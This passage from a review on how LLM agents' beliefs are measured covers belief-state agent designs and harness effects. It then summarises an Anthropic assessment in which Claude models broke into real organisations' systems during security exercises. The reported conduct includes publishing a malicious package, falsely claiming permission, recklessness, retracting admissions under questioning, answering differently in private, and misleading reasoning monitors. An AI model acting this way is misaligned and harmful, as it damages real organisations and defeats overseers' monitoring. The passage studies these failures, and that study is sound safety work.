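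The agent can act on something it learned during the episode only if this text records it, so an evaluator can read everything from the episode that could affect the action. The agent can still choose a bad action when its belief is accurate.

This design changes the agent being tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as with the full record in most tasks, or better, but the DeepSeek models generally did worse. Mistakes carried over from one belief to the next, such as a false assumption that a secret code couldn't repeat a character, or invented memories of earlier steps. If a customer answered "I'm not sure", an agent might leave its belief unchanged and then ask the same question again, because it had no record of having asked. The design also changed how the agents gathered information. In a programming task, an untrained model asked the user roughly six questions before submitting its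 code, compared with 2.8 when it had the full record.

Training can remove some of these weaknesses. In a game where the player guesses a three-character code, a program could calculate exactly which characters were still possible in each position. Lidayan and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model when its written belief matched this calculation. After training, it outperformed a version trained with the full history.

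Singh and colleagues use a looser version of the design, in which the action model also sees the latest observation, so its choice may depend on something the list of claims leaves out. The belief model isn't allowed to write plans or intentions, so it can't simply pass instructions to the action model. But part of its reward depends on whether the action model succeeds, and a false claim could still help it succeed. When they removed the rewards for accurate and consistent claims, the average success rate fell from 79.3% to 60.8% with their larger model but only from 72.8% to 71.3% with the smaller one. Good results therefore don't guarantee that the written beliefs are accurate, even when the agent relies on them.

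### The effect of the surrounding software

An agent's beliefs also depend on its harness, the software that shows it observations and carries out its actions. One harness may run a command and show the agent the error message when it fails. Another may block the command as too risky, so the agent learns only that it was not allowed. *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (Yi and Song, 2027) compared six harnesses using the same model and the same coding tasks. One harness showed everything, while others added summaries, blocked risky commands, recorded repairs in detail or skipped resource-intensive checks.

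The model reported its beliefs about progress, risks, likely failures and the best next action, then predicted how these beliefs would develop over several imagined steps. Its judgements of progress, risk and the chance of recovery under the harness that showed everything matched those under the harness that added summaries 69% of the time with one imagined step, and 50% of the time with eight.

Yi and Song then compared the recommended actions, sorted into six broad categories. They ranked 840 matched pairs of reports by how much their beliefs about progress, failures and future numbers differed. The recommended actions fell into different categories 28% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the most similar beliefs, and 59.5% of the time in the quarter with the least similar beliefs.

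The model only imagined the later steps and recommended actions without taking them, so this is an association between two kinds of statement. Some of the measured differences may also be differences in wording. A finer measure of disagreement about the next action was at its maximum no matter how many steps the model imagined, which would be surprising if it captured only real disagreements. Still, the results are a reason to treat a stated belief as a property of a model in a particular harness. If a developer reran STOCKTAKE with software that summarised each weekly report, the detection rates could change even with the same model.

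### Beliefs about whether the situation is real

Benchmark designers often ask agents about facts within a task, such as whether a port is blocked, but seldom ask whether they think the port is real. An agent that believes it is being tested may behave differently without saying so. This belief is hard to grade inside a benchmark because every episode is a test, so an agent that always wrote "This is a simulation" would be right every time, even if it had ignored all the evidence.

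In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which examines four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during security exercises with fictional targets. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In July, Anthropic had said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation because it had relied solely on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

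The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository while repeatedly writing that its environment was simulated. Anthropic showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate instances of the model. Those instances judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems, whereas the original reasoning had clearly said so about only 1%. The evidence therefore supported a different conclusion, which the model was capable of drawing. This comparison doesn't show what the acting instance believed, because the separate instances weren't carrying out a plan and hadn't spent hours treating the environment as a simulation.

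To test whether the belief drove the action, Anthropic edited the saved record and restarted the model from that point. Stronger signs that the systems were real, placed just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, raised the share of runs in which it wrote that they might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from following its original route, and in 22% of the runs with that statement it looked for a simulated alternative.

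The written belief may have had little to do with the action, or the model may have acted on its belief but given too little weight to the harm it would do if the systems were real. If a model thinks there is a 5% chance that the systems are real and proceeds anyway, its action is consistent with its belief if it barely cares about the harm, but that would make it reckless rather than mistaken. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased and that its behaviour was also reckless.

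Questioning changed Mythos 5's statements more than its behaviour. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, but in 27% when told that the answer would stay private. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Anthropic also used tools that translate internal activations into words. In 19% of the actions where the model called the environment simulated, these tools gave some sign that it was real. The tools can produce false readings, and Anthropic regards this evidence as inconclusive.

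The written belief mattered much more for an unreleased research model in another incident. The model had tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company. In reruns from the point where it recognised the name, it backed off in only 5.5% of cases. It backed off every time when Anthropic started its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never when the statement called the environment a simulation.

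Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company. A benchmark that measured only this belief would have recorded a knowing-doing gap, because the model believed something accurate and then acted harmfully. But in 75% of its answers the model also said it had permission, apparently because it could reach the company's website from the exercise and the name matched that of its fictional target. Its actions depended on this belief about permission, much as Claude Sonnet 5's shortage at the blocked port may have depended on when it expected its deliveries. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference to what the model did, but a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of runs in which it touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and a stronger instruction from the operator cut it to zero. When Anthropic asked who had given permission,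 the model conceded every time that it had none for a real company's systems.

Incorrect beliefs of this kind can also mislead a grader. Anthropic checked the incident records with monitors that read the models' reasoning. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because they treated the model's stated belief that the environment was simulated as evidence that it was.

Anthropic later built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. That statement was true, so the experiment can't show how often they would make it and act on it when it was false.
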